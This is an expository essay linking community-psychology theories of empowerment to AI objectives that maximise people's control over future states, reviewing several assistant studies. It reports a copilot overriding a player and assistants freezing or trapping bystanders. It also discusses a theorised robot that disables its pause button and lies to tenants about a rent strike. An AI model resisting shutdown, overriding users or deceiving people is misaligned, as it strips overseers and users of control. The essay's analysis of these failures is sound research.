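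Some people experience power as something they share with a group. In *Agency and Communion in the Conceptualization of Empowerment*, a dissertation whose committee Rappaport chaired, Van Uchelen (2005) studied how people experience collective strength in their communities. He described it as a circle or field that includes the individual and extends beyond them. A questionnaire about one's own ability to lead would probably miss this experience.

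Not every feminist agreed with Riger's line of argument. Celia Kitzinger had argued in 1991 that calling control a masculine concern revives an old myth that women have a separate sphere of competence and an inferior grasp of politics. Others warned that appeals to community and family harmony can silence people with less power. In a small example from the New Haven council, some parents admitted they hesitated to raise problems for fear of antagonizing their child's teachers. Their ties to the school kept them quiet, and a little more interest in control would have helped them.

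### Making impact part of the process

Lauren Cattaneo and Aliya Chapman proposed a revision in 2010 that they called the empowerment process model. It describes what a person who lacks power does to gain some, in a cycle that can repeat many times:

1. She sets a goal that matters to her personally and would increase her power.
2. She draws on her self-efficacy, knowledge and competence, meaning her belief that she can act, what she knows about the situation, and her skills.
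3. She acts.
4. She observes what impact the action had and reflects on it.
5. She adjusts her goal, her beliefs or her plan, and tries again.

Social context affects every step. Self-efficacy belongs to Zimmerman's intrapersonal component, knowledge and competence fit roughly under the interactional one, and action is the behavioral one. Cattaneo and Chapman added the goal at the start and the impact at the end.

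Under Zimmerman's definition, the parent's suggestion of trimesters counts toward the behavioral component whatever happens next, but the process model also requires the parent to notice that the council didn't act on it and work out why. The parent might then find two sympathetic teachers before the next meeting. If the council still took no action, the parent would have learned more about the school but would not yet have got what they wanted.

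Like Balcazar and colleagues, Cattaneo and Chapman did not count a rise in self-efficacy alone as empowerment, which directly answers Riger's worry about feelings. The goal step partly answers her other objection, because the person chooses the goal, and the goal can be about other people. *Evaluating interventions with victims of intimate partner violence*, which draws on the model, cites Kasturirangan's argument that programs for abused women should follow the women's own values. A woman who puts her family's well-being before her own, or turns down the options a program offers because they won't work for her, may still be going through an empowerment process.

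One weakness is that the person herself judges the impact. If the school had changed its calendar for its own reasons, the parent might have credited herself. Cattaneo and Goodman later defined empowerment as a "meaningful shift in the experience of power" that a person achieves by dealing with other people. Requiring dealings with others rules out a change that happens only in someone's head, but the definition still relies on the person's own sense of her power. Parents and students at High School in the Community dealt with the teachers and came away feeling more influential, so they seem to satisfy this definition even though the teachers still had the final say.

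The model's view of competence is another weak point. *Smartphones, citizen science, and the fight against gender-based violence in rural Tanzania* uses the model, partly because it starts from goals that people define themselves and because researchers can measure its parts. But the paper criticizes the model for treating competence narrowly as skills and ignoring social and material assets. The New Haven case supports that criticism, because the council's parents and students needed a budget and a way to reach the people they represented, and better skills would not have given them either.

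Pratto (2016) goes further and leaves feelings out, defining empowerment as the state of being able to achieve one's goals. In her account, power comes from a person's capacity combined with what the environment makes possible, so a mistaken sense of power does not make anyone empowered. But this definition depends heavily on what people want. One New Haven parent liked to feel comfortable with a school but said, "I don't feel like I need to control it." If the school suited this parent, Pratto's definition would count the parent as empowered despite having no part in running it. Cattaneo and Chapman avoid this result because they count only goals that would increase a person's power, but they then have less to say about people who are content to leave the decisions to others. Which answer is better depends on whether the parent's contentment was a considered choice or, as some of the interviews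 suggest, a habit from schools where parents had never had a say.

### Building power with other people

In an article published online in 2011 and in print in 2012, Christens kept Zimmerman's three components and added a fourth, the relational component. This component covers the psychological side of the interactions that allow people to use power together. He was interested in what he called transformative power, which people exercise collectively, through organization, to change the conditions they live in. If people build and use this kind of power through relationships, a theory of psychological empowerment that leaves relationships out misses part of how empowerment works.

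The component has five elements. The table sets them beside what the New Haven study reported about the council.

| Element | What the person can do | What happened on the council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collaborative competence | Form relationships and act as part of a group | Members came to think of themselves mainly as individuals |
| Bridging social divisions | Build trust with people unlike themselves | Parents openly doubted that students were mature enough for some decisions |
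| Facilitating others' empowerment | Help other people take on influence | A teacher pressed the students for their views on hiring, and one answered |
| Mobilizing networks | Draw the people they know into action | Teachers could meet daily, while parents and students had no means to organize |
| Passing on a legacy | Prepare those who will take over | Finding a member willing to chair the council became harder over time |

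The elements describe what one person is able and inclined to do, but much of the right-hand column describes the setting. A parent may have been excellent at mobilizing other parents but had no list of their phone numbers. Even so, the relational component explains more about this council than felt control does, because it helps show why ten votes lost to five.

Christens relied on earlier studies for support. In 1995, Speer and colleagues compared two similar community organizing initiatives and found that participants had higher psychological empowerment in the one that emphasized relationships more than issues. This result is suggestive, but the initiatives may have differed in many other ways. Russell and colleagues studied young leaders of gay-straight alliances, school clubs that bring together gay and straight students. They identified a relational form of empowerment, in which members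 drew confidence from belonging to the group and wanted to pass its values on to future members.

Christens did not assume that more relationships always mean more power. He cited the sociologist Ronald Burt's idea of structural holes, the gaps between clusters of people who know one another well. Someone whose contacts span such a gap can have more power than someone whose friends all know each other, partly because she passes news between the clusters. A questionnaire that only counted ties would miss this advantage, which makes the component harder to measure.

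He also conceded that psychologists don't usually add a component like this. They tend to divide qualities into feeling, thinking and behavior, and researchers could fit relationships under those headings, for example by counting mobilizing a network as behavior. His best reason for a separate component is that knowing power comes from relationships is different from being in relationships that provide it. The Portuguese study of 861 young people later measured this component alongside the other three.

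The relational component answers Riger's objection about connection better than her objection about feelings. Christens hoped it would also weaken Perkins's complaint that too few studies look at actual power. The component does bring the measures closer to how people get power, but a parent could have all five abilities and still face a faculty that refuses to carry out the council's decisions.

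Other theorists place actual power outside the individual. Jennings and colleagues' theory of youth empowerment, which *The theory of integrated empowerment in the transition to adulthood* reviews, includes equitable power-sharing between young people and adults as one of its six dimensions, so students' confidence alone would not be enough. *Building Community Power*, Christens's introduction to a handbook on community empowerment, uses "community power" for people's collective capacity to influence the systems that affect their lives. A researcher could look for that capacity in New Haven by counting how often parents and students, acting together, got a decision that most of the teachers opposed. Gruber's meeting notes are good evidence on this, and the clearest case is the vote on ninth graders in the council's first year.

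## AI assistants trained to maximize a person's control over future states

AI researchers use information-theoretic empowerment to measure how far a person's actions determine future states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) defined it in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, and other researchers have since trained AI assistants to increase it for the people they help. The measure leaves out what people believe about themselves. Gruber and Trickett likewise judged influence in New Haven by what the council decided rather than by how influential people felt.

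Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a goal that would suit any organism or robot, so that designers would not have to write a new one each time. They did not have assistants in mind. More sugar helps a bacterium, higher rank helps a chimpanzee and more money helps a person because each widens the range of things they can do next. Players of the board game Othello improved when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. The researchers summarized their idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

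### Control in bits

The number of options is a poor measure of control, because several options may lead to the same result, and one option may lead to different results on different days. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv therefore borrowed from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study how much information can be sent over a noisy line. They treated a person's action as the message sent and what happens later as the signal received at the other end.

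The unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. It takes two such questions to find out which of four equally likely things happened, so that uncertainty is two bits. The general formula for the uncertainty about a later state *S*, which information theorists call its entropy, is:

*H(S) = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s)*

Here *p(s)* is the probability of each possible state, and the sum runs over all of them. Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty disappears when someone learns which action *A* the person took:

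*I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)*

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Information-theoretic empowerment is the largest value that mutual information can reach:

*empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)*

The maximum runs over every way of choosing actions, meaning every set of probabilities *p(a)* that a person could give to them.

Suppose a tenant with a broken boiler can complain or keep quiet. If she complains, the landlord fixes it nine times out of ten, and if she keeps quiet, one time out of ten. When she is equally likely to do either, the uncertainty about whether he will fix it is 1 bit. Once we know what she did, about 0.47 bits remain, so the score is about 0.53 bits. If another landlord fixes the boiler half the time whatever his tenant does, the score is zero, even if he gives her several ways to complain. The sociopolitical control scale would reflect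 this difference between the landlords only if their tenants had noticed it.

The 2005 definition counted only results that the agent can perceive. In an example from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make one particular neuron fire. The patient never perceives the result, so this control adds nothing to the patient's score. Researchers who build assistants have generally replaced the agent's perceptions with the state of the whole modelled world, so a change that the person never notices can count. This makes the measure easier to use, but it drops the only part of the original definition that concerned what the person knows.

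### A tenant with four options

When every action has one certain result, the empowerment formula simplifies to log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment — An Introduction*).

Suppose the tenant has four options. She can press the landlord, who will patch the old boiler. She can call the city inspector, who will order a new one. She can buy an electric heater and deduct the cost from her rent. Or she can organize her neighbors, and the landlord will repair the whole building. These are four distinct outcomes, so her potential empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

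Now suppose she has heard of only the first two. She can then choose between two outcomes, at most 1 bit of control, but the score stays at 2 bits because the maximum covers every action open to her, including those she doesn't know about. The table compares three things an assistant might do for her.

| What the assistant does | Potential empowerment | The most she can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 bits | 1 bit |
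| Arranges four more options with new outcomes, without telling her | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Explains the four options she already has | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Gives her four buttons, one for each outcome, and does the rest | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Training an assistant to raise the score would reward it for the unknown options but not for the explanation, though only the explanation and the buttons help her.

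The measure gives 2 bits both to the tenant with the buttons and to a tenant who knows the housing code and runs the campaign herself, but the two differ in nearly everything that community psychologists would ask about. The tenant with the buttons doesn't need to know that the inspector exists or what influences him, so the interactional component of her psychological empowerment could be close to nothing. All she does is press a button, and her neighbors might get their repairs without anyone knocking on a door.

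The theory can account for knowledge to some extent. Salge, Glackin and Polani also define versions of the score that depend on how well an agent can tell which situation it is in. Suppose one office handles complaints about private buildings and another handles city-owned ones, and the tenant doesn't know which kind she lives in. If the two are equally likely, a call to either office gets the boiler fixed half the time, so her choice of office gives her zero bits. Once she knows who owns the building, the choice gives her 1 bit. An assistant could therefore be rewarded for telling her, but only if the designer had modelled which situations she can tell apart. Most of the assistance research leaves this out, and newer objectives try to fix that by including a person's knowledge.

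### Potential and effective empowerment

The quantity Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined is potential empowerment, the influence a person would have if they acted to maximize it. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, given how they actually act. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a hiker. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there has potential empowerment because they could take any of the trails down. Effective empowerment comes from going down different trails.

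Suppose the tenant now knows all four options. If she picks each with equal probability, her effective empowerment is 2 bits, the maximum. If she presses the landlord 70% of the time and chooses each of the others 10% of the time, it is about 1.36 bits. If she always calls the inspector, because a new boiler is the best outcome for her, it is zero. The result is predictable, so learning what she did removes no uncertainty.

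The formula ranks people oddly. In Zimmerman's account, an empowered person understands which action will work, so she is often predictable. The formula scores her lower than a tenant who chooses actions at random.

Effective empowerment reflects changes in a person's purposes as well as randomness in her actions. A tenant who sometimes wants a quick fix and sometimes wants a better building may choose differently each time for good reasons, and her score goes up. But the score is calculated state by state. If she presses the landlord in summer and calls the inspector in winter, and the season is part of the state, then her choice in each state is fixed and she scores zero again. Only variation that the state doesn't explain raises the score, and it counts the same whether it comes from a whim or from a purpose that the model doesn't include.

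Researchers don't always distinguish potential from effective empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about how helping one person can reduce a bystander's control, illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms. The agent with a key gets the higher score, even if it never uses the key. That describes potential empowerment well, but under the formula for effective empowerment, an unused key adds nothing to the score.

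### Helping without guessing the goal

Designers like the measure because the assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants. The usual approach is to infer a goal from what the person does and then help with it. This works badly when people act against their own goals, aren't sure what their goals are, or change their minds. An assistant that guesses wrong may efficiently help with the wrong goal.

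Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were the first to try the alternative with real people. They describe someone facing a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person through, and Du and colleagues preferred clearing a path because the person remains the main actor. The measure does not fully capture this preference, since a robot that carried people wherever they pointed could score just as well as one that cleared the way.

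The first test of the idea used a grid, where a simulated person walked toward a goal but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table gives results from 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person, with steps averaged over the successful trials.

| What the assistant worked from | Reached the goal | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
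| Two candidate goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Every square as a candidate goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| The person's potential empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

An assistant that inferred the person's goal sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither of them moved again. An assistant that increased potential empowerment never got stuck this way, but the person needed nearly twice as many steps as with an assistant that guessed the goal well, so knowing what someone wants is still better when it is possible.

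Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. A copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the site. Computing the player's control over future states exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each position and rewarded the copilot for how widely the endpoints varied. Each player flew 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the extra reward, with the order balanced across players. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the extra reward and 17% without it, a large and statistically significant difference.

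The copilot helped mostly by keeping the craft slow and steady. When the researchers gave the extra reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing, because a hovering craft can still move to many places and a landed one can't.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, illustrate the same problem with a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer choices of vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them for that reason. Commitments generally close off options, and so do many campaigns. For example, a tenants' association that votes to strike gives up several other things it could have done.

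Myers, Ellis and colleagues changed the target to effective empowerment, partly because it is easier to estimate. It can be estimated from what people did, whereas potential empowerment requires knowing what would happen if they acted in ways they never do. The method trains a model to predict later states with and without the person's current action as an input. The assistant earns a reward when including the action improves the prediction, because that means the action made a difference.

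They tested it in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to copy human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 with this assistant, 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 5 with the method from 2020. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. In one episode, the assistant ignored a nearly full pot, waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty one, and then added another onion there. It got more reward for building on its partner's choice than for doing the more efficient task alone.

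They also proved that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on how well people do on average at whatever they want, provided that their goals are spread evenly over all possible states, every state is reachable, and the assistant looks far enough ahead.

Much depends on the first assumption. Ji, Levine and colleagues show that without something like it, when some goals are more likely than others, a state with high potential empowerment may give the person no advantage at all. Where states vary continuously, the score can grow without limit while the benefit shrinks toward zero. For example, a thermostat with a thousand settings between 20 and 21 degrees offers about 10 bits and a switch that turns the heating on or off offers 1, but the switch is more useful in a cold apartment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the related criticism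 that the 2005 measure has no clear connection to people's ability to reach goals and ignores their limited rationality.

### An agent that increases its own control

Until recently, researchers could estimate potential empowerment only in small worlds. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a collection of skills together with a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Each skill is trained to have results that are easy to tell apart from those of the others. The number of distinguishable skills available from a state is a lower estimate of its potential empowerment, and the policy seeks out the states where this estimate is highest.

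In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent received no reward for playing well. It unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per round, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier methods that also received no outside reward. It gathered wood, made tools, fought off zombies and, early in training, built a shelter.

The researchers had to choose what the agent would get credit for controlling. In Crafter they counted only the items it carried, because otherwise it might have learned skills such as lowering its own health on purpose. Anyone who used the method for an assistant would similarly have to decide which parts of a person's life count.

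This agent increases its own control, not a person's, so none of the three components of psychological empowerment applies to it. It is relevant here because it makes potential empowerment practical to estimate in more complicated settings. It also shows why it matters whose control an agent is trained to increase. Collecting resources and resisting threats were useful to the agent in Crafter, and they could well be useful to an assistant with the same aim outside a game.

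### A coding assistant that stops where a choice begins

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a large language model that suggests code while a programmer types. They wanted it to write only the obvious part and leave the rest to the programmer, because programmers often accept a large block of suggested code and then have to find and fix the one part that rests on a wrong assumption.

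Their training method needs only finished programs and no ratings from people. It has four steps:

1. Take a program and pick a random point in it. Everything before that point is the current state.
2. Ask a language model how likely the text that follows is, given only the text so far. The model doesn't see the problem that the program is meant to solve.
3. Find the longest stretch of the following text that the model still considers likely enough.
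4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

The rule in the third step is:

*i\* = the largest i for which −log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η*

A token is a word or a piece of one, and the researchers choose the threshold *η*. In the main simulated tests it was 0.32, so the stretch ended before the token that would take its overall probability below about 80%. If the next three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 95% and 98%, their combined probability is 84%, so the stretch includes all three. If the fourth has a probability of 30%, the total falls to 25%, so the stretch ends before it. Presumably the programmer is choosing between several reasonable ways to continue at that point.

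The connection with effective empowerment is that the mutual information between the next thing a person types and the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about what they will type. If that uncertainty is low, typing it gives them little influence, so the assistant may as well type it for them. Ellis and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from a single example, the text the person actually wrote, and acknowledge that this is rough.

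The bigger difficulty is that an unpredictable choice isn't necessarily an important one. The name of a variable may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does, while the choice of whether a loop runs to the last item or stops one short may look entirely predictable and be the source of a bug. Under the rule, the assistant leaves the name to the programmer and may write the loop itself.

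In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens, for at most 50 rounds. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests on 554 competition problems. The comparison column shows the best result from several alternatives, including the same model without training and versions trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens.

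| Assistant model | Simulated programmer | Trained with the stopping rule | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The stopping rule performed best every time, though in the fifth row the gap is about the size of the standard error. With Llama 3.3 as the programmer, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had more of its suggestions accepted but led to fewer working programs, so acceptance alone is a poor measure of help. The comparisons don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so some of the advantage could come from the other assistants hindering the programmer.

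The researchers then ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two small Python problems, such as moving a player around a grid with lava. They spent 25 minutes without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used the stopping rule, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

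Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) expected to enjoy using the assistant with the stopping rule more, and 17 thought they had to delete less of its work. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. The *p*-value of 0.015 for the preference matches a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give about 0.03, which is still reasonable evidence for such a small group.

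In a pilot, people had preferred a much looser threshold than the one in the simulations. With *η* = 4, the stretch continues until its probability falls to about 6%, so it can run past several points where the programmer might have done something else. In the earlier example, it would have included the fourth token. The assistant that people liked was still more restrained than the alternative.

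Participants had also worked on the problem for 25 minutes before they saw either assistant. By then they probably knew what they wanted to write, which is when a tool that finishes the obvious part is most welcome. A beginner who doesn't know how to start might have preferred the longer suggestions.

### What each design leaves to the person

None of these projects set out to measure psychological empowerment, but each leaves the person with something to believe, understand or do.

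| Design | Intrapersonal component | Interactional component | Behavioral component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander copilot (2020) | The survey asked players about their control | Neither trained for nor measured | Players steer, and the copilot changes some of their commands |
| Overcooked assistant (2024) | No real people took part | No real people took part | The assistant builds on its partner's moves |
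| Coding assistant (2025) | Not measured | Neither trained for nor measured | The programmer writes the less predictable parts |

The Lunar Lander study has the only direct evidence on felt control. Players rated whether they had enough control over the lander, averaging 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other. The difference was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers corrected for having asked seven such questions (*p* = 0.175). With 20 players, a real difference of this size could easily have failed the stricter test. Players commented that they liked the steadiness but had less control of the side thrusters. Success rates doubled, but the evidence that people felt more in control is only suggestive, so success and felt control should be measured separately.

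None of the three projects tested participants' understanding. The copilot never showed players why the craft kept tipping over, and the coding assistant doesn't explain the code it writes. Ellis and colleagues asked participants which suggestions were more relevant, which assistant's work they deleted more often and which assistant they would rather use. They did not ask whether participants could explain their finished programs, and they do not report how many solved the problem.

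The coding assistant does best on the behavioral component. In the user study, people accepted about 17 suggestions each from the assistant with the stopping rule and about 21 from the other. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, each person took roughly 730 characters from the first assistant and 1,700 from the second. People who took less text from the assistant presumably wrote more themselves, and what they wrote was more likely to involve a decision. Leaving decisions to programmers preserves some participation, regardless of its effect on their skills over time, which researchers have studied separately.

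Like the parents and students on the New Haven council, a programmer who accepts or rejects complete functions has a veto but little say over what is proposed. An assistant that stops early gives the programmer a chance to propose something before there is a finished answer to approve.

This is still a narrow kind of participation, because the programmer works alone and decides how to write a program that somebody else has specified. Most of what community psychologists count as behavior involves other people, and often a dispute about what the goal should be. The assistant's training data contain finished programs and no such disputes, so the stopping rule can find places where one programmer might continue differently, but not places where a team or the program's users ought to have a say.

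## AI objectives that count several people and what each one knows

An assistant that moves boxes out of one person's way may put them where someone else needs to walk. This problem did not arise for the Lunar Lander copilot, the Overcooked assistant or the coding assistant, because each served one person with no bystanders. More recent work on AI objectives counts several people. Some of it also models what each person knows and how well they choose, which brings the objectives closer to the interactional component of psychological empowerment.

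### What helping one person costs another

Researchers at the University of Washington built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds, for *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Each world is a grid of 25 squares with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, earn a point on reaching it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's control over future states without giving it either person's goal. The training did not take the bystander's control into account.

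They then measured what the training had done to the bystander, using an assistant that acts at random as the baseline:

*disempowerment = bystander's control with the random assistant − bystander's control with the trained assistant*

Each term adds up the bystander's control over a whole episode, with later steps counting slightly less. To estimate control at each step, a computer simulates each of the bystander's possible moves, lets everyone move at random for two more steps, and calculates how much the first move affects where the bystander ends up.

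The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four versions of the assistant. They trained each version in two ways, either to increase the user's control or to infer the user's goal and serve it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's control | Trained to infer the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
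| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper counts any drop, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders would still produce a drop in about half of the layouts. The top two rows are therefore weak evidence of a general tendency, and only the 96% is clearly alarming. The layouts were also unusual, because the program that generated them always started the user next to boxes that could trap them, so the rates can't show how often a robot in a home or hospital would cause such drops.

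In the worst layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the episode, and one that could also pull them built a narrow gap and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it by accident, so the measure counts leaving the bystander stuck as disempowering them.

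The assistant that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. The researchers suspect that an assistant guessing at the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. An assistant trained to increase the user's control has less reason to freeze the bystander, because it already calculates that control as if the bystander moved at random. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) titled the first version of the paper *When Empowerment Disempowers*. That title looks too narrow given the comparison in the table, because serving one person's inferred goal did at least as much damage as empowering one person.

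The researchers also proved a condition under which the bystander must end up with less control. Suppose that some actions help the user but each reduce the bystander's control by at least a certain amount. The bystander is worse off if the trained assistant takes these actions often enough that the total loss exceeds anything the bystander gains from the assistant's other actions. This is close to simple arithmetic, but it gives designers a reason to check how often an assistant takes such actions, as well as whether the building has bottlenecks.

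As a remedy, the researchers trained the assistant to increase the sum of both people's control, using 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before their goal counted. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new one increased the bystander's control in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum also weighted the two people equally, and the researchers had no principled way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

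Nothing in this work rewards an assistant for improving anyone's understanding. The simulated people plan their routes perfectly, and the estimate of control replaces their plans with random moves, so a bystander who understood the layout would get the same score as one who did not.

This measure depends on whose actions affect the outcome. If an assistant carried the bystander to every square in turn, the measure would fall because the bystander's own moves would have no effect, while a measure of which squares the bystander can reach would stay the same. How much the bystander does makes no difference to the measure, as long as the outcome depends on what they do.

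The objective leaves out power that people gain by acting together, because even its joint version only adds two separate scores. Treating the other person's moves as random makes this worse. Suppose a door opens only when two people push it at once, and the other person pushes at random one time in five. Someone who pushes half the time has about 0.11 bits of control over the door. If the two agreed on when to push, they would have a full bit of control between them, but neither person's score would reflect the agreement.

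### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham replace control over states with the ability to reach goals. They call the AI system a robot, though it could be software. The robot has a list of goals a person might have and a model of how that person would act to pursue each one, but it does not infer which goal the person has.

The objective is built in stages. Each stage lists properties that a good measure should have, then gives a proof of which formulas satisfy them.

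| Stage | Formula | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | *C* = chance of reaching a goal, reduced for delay | How well a person would do if they pursued this goal |
| Individual power | *I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ, summed over goals | Roughly how many goals the person can reach, in bits |
| Everyone's power now | *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), summed over people | A total in which the least powerful people count most |
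| Long-term power | *L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^t × 2^(−η*P*))^ρ], summed over time | A total that penalizes bad periods and bad risks |
| The robot's choice | Probability of an action rises with the *L* it is expected to lead to | Usually, but not always, the most empowering action |

E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ makes the distant future count for less. The designer chooses the values of the other Greek letters. Heitzig and Potham deliberately make the last stage imperfect because they expect any measure of power to miss something important, and a robot that maximized the measure could do great harm to whatever it missed.

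Among other requirements, a measure of individual power must treat all goals alike, ignore goals that are out of reach, and score reliable results above uncertain ones. The last requirement distinguishes it from potential empowerment. Suppose a tenant can hire one of two contractors. The first will install a gas boiler or an oil boiler, depending on a coin toss, and the second will install a heat pump or electric heaters, also by coin toss. Her potential empowerment is 1 bit, because her choice determines which two results are possible. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favor, her individual power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because she can't count on getting any particular kind of heating.

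For groups, they require the total to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, and to stay the same when an all-powerful person is added. If two neighbors have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so *P* is 0. If the robot takes away one neighbor's only bit, that neighbor alone contributes 1 to the sum, and *P* falls below 0 no matter how much the other neighbor gains. An assistant that added the two scores, like the joint version in Disempower-Grid, would accept this trade as soon as the other neighbor gained more than 1 bit. Raising ξ to 2 protects a person's last bit against gains by as many as three others.

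### Long menus and an off switch

Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in several toy situations. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who makes more mistakes when the list is long. The table applies their formula with ζ = 2 to a fairly careful person (a rationality setting of 3).

| Options offered | Chance of getting the one she wants | Individual power | Potential empowerment |
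| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 87% | 1.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |

A robot that maximized potential empowerment would keep lengthening the list, but this one would stop at about 19 options. Heitzig and Potham present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people. But at ζ = 2, the best list always gives a reasonably careful person only about a 50% chance of getting what she wants, which sounds fairly overwhelming. At ζ = 5, the robot would offer her about five options and she would succeed about 84% of the time, so a stronger preference for reliability seems wise.

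The robot would also ask people to confirm their commands. For someone who makes a mistake 10% of the time and loses 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay, asking once raises the capability from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because it adds delay. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people reach more of their goals when others behave predictably.

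The most troubling prediction is that the robot may stop people from switching it off. It would usually prevent people from destroying it, since they would permanently lose its help. It would usually let them pause it, but not always. For a person with a great deal of power, the robot keeps the pause button working only if *p* × *d* is less than about 1, where *p* is the probability that the person presses the button at each step and *d* is the number of bits they would lose while the robot was paused. If its help is worth 10 bits, the robot disables the button once the person is likely to press it more than about one time in eleven. People who depend more on the robot therefore have less say over whether it runs, and the robot takes that say away to increase their measured power.

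### Whether the robot would teach

The objective takes a model of human behavior as an input. That model can describe how people respond to what the robot has already done, including what it has told them, so the robot need not treat a person's understanding as fixed. With such a model, anything that helps a person choose better raises their power.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham (2025) give an example in which a robot can do task A or task B and a person has two buttons. If the robot does task A without asking, the person's power is 0 bits, since one goal is certain and the other impossible. If it leaves the buttons unlabeled, the person has to guess, and power falls to −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, power rises to as much as 1 bit. Potential empowerment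 is 1 bit with or without the labels. In the 2026 paper, they prove that with one perfectly rational person, a robot that can commit to a plan never does worse by announcing the plan it would have followed anyway.

This improves on the objectives that ignore what a person knows. The tenant who has heard of only two of her four options would have more individual power if an assistant explained the others, provided the model predicted she would then use them. Otherwise, the assistant would gain nothing by explaining them. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to share useful information and teach skills, but they call this an intuition and do not derive it.

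Heitzig and Potham also point out that the robot may have reason to mislead people about one another. Suppose each tenant in a building would join a rent strike if she believed the others were joining, but none does. A robot could tell each tenant that the rest had already signed up. The strike might then go ahead, and everyone's measured power would rise because of a lie. For a community psychologist, this is a serious flaw, since the interactional component is about understanding how a setting really works. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for any gap between what people believe about others' behavior and what its own model predicts. That would cover the lie about the strike, but apparently not a lie about the housing code.

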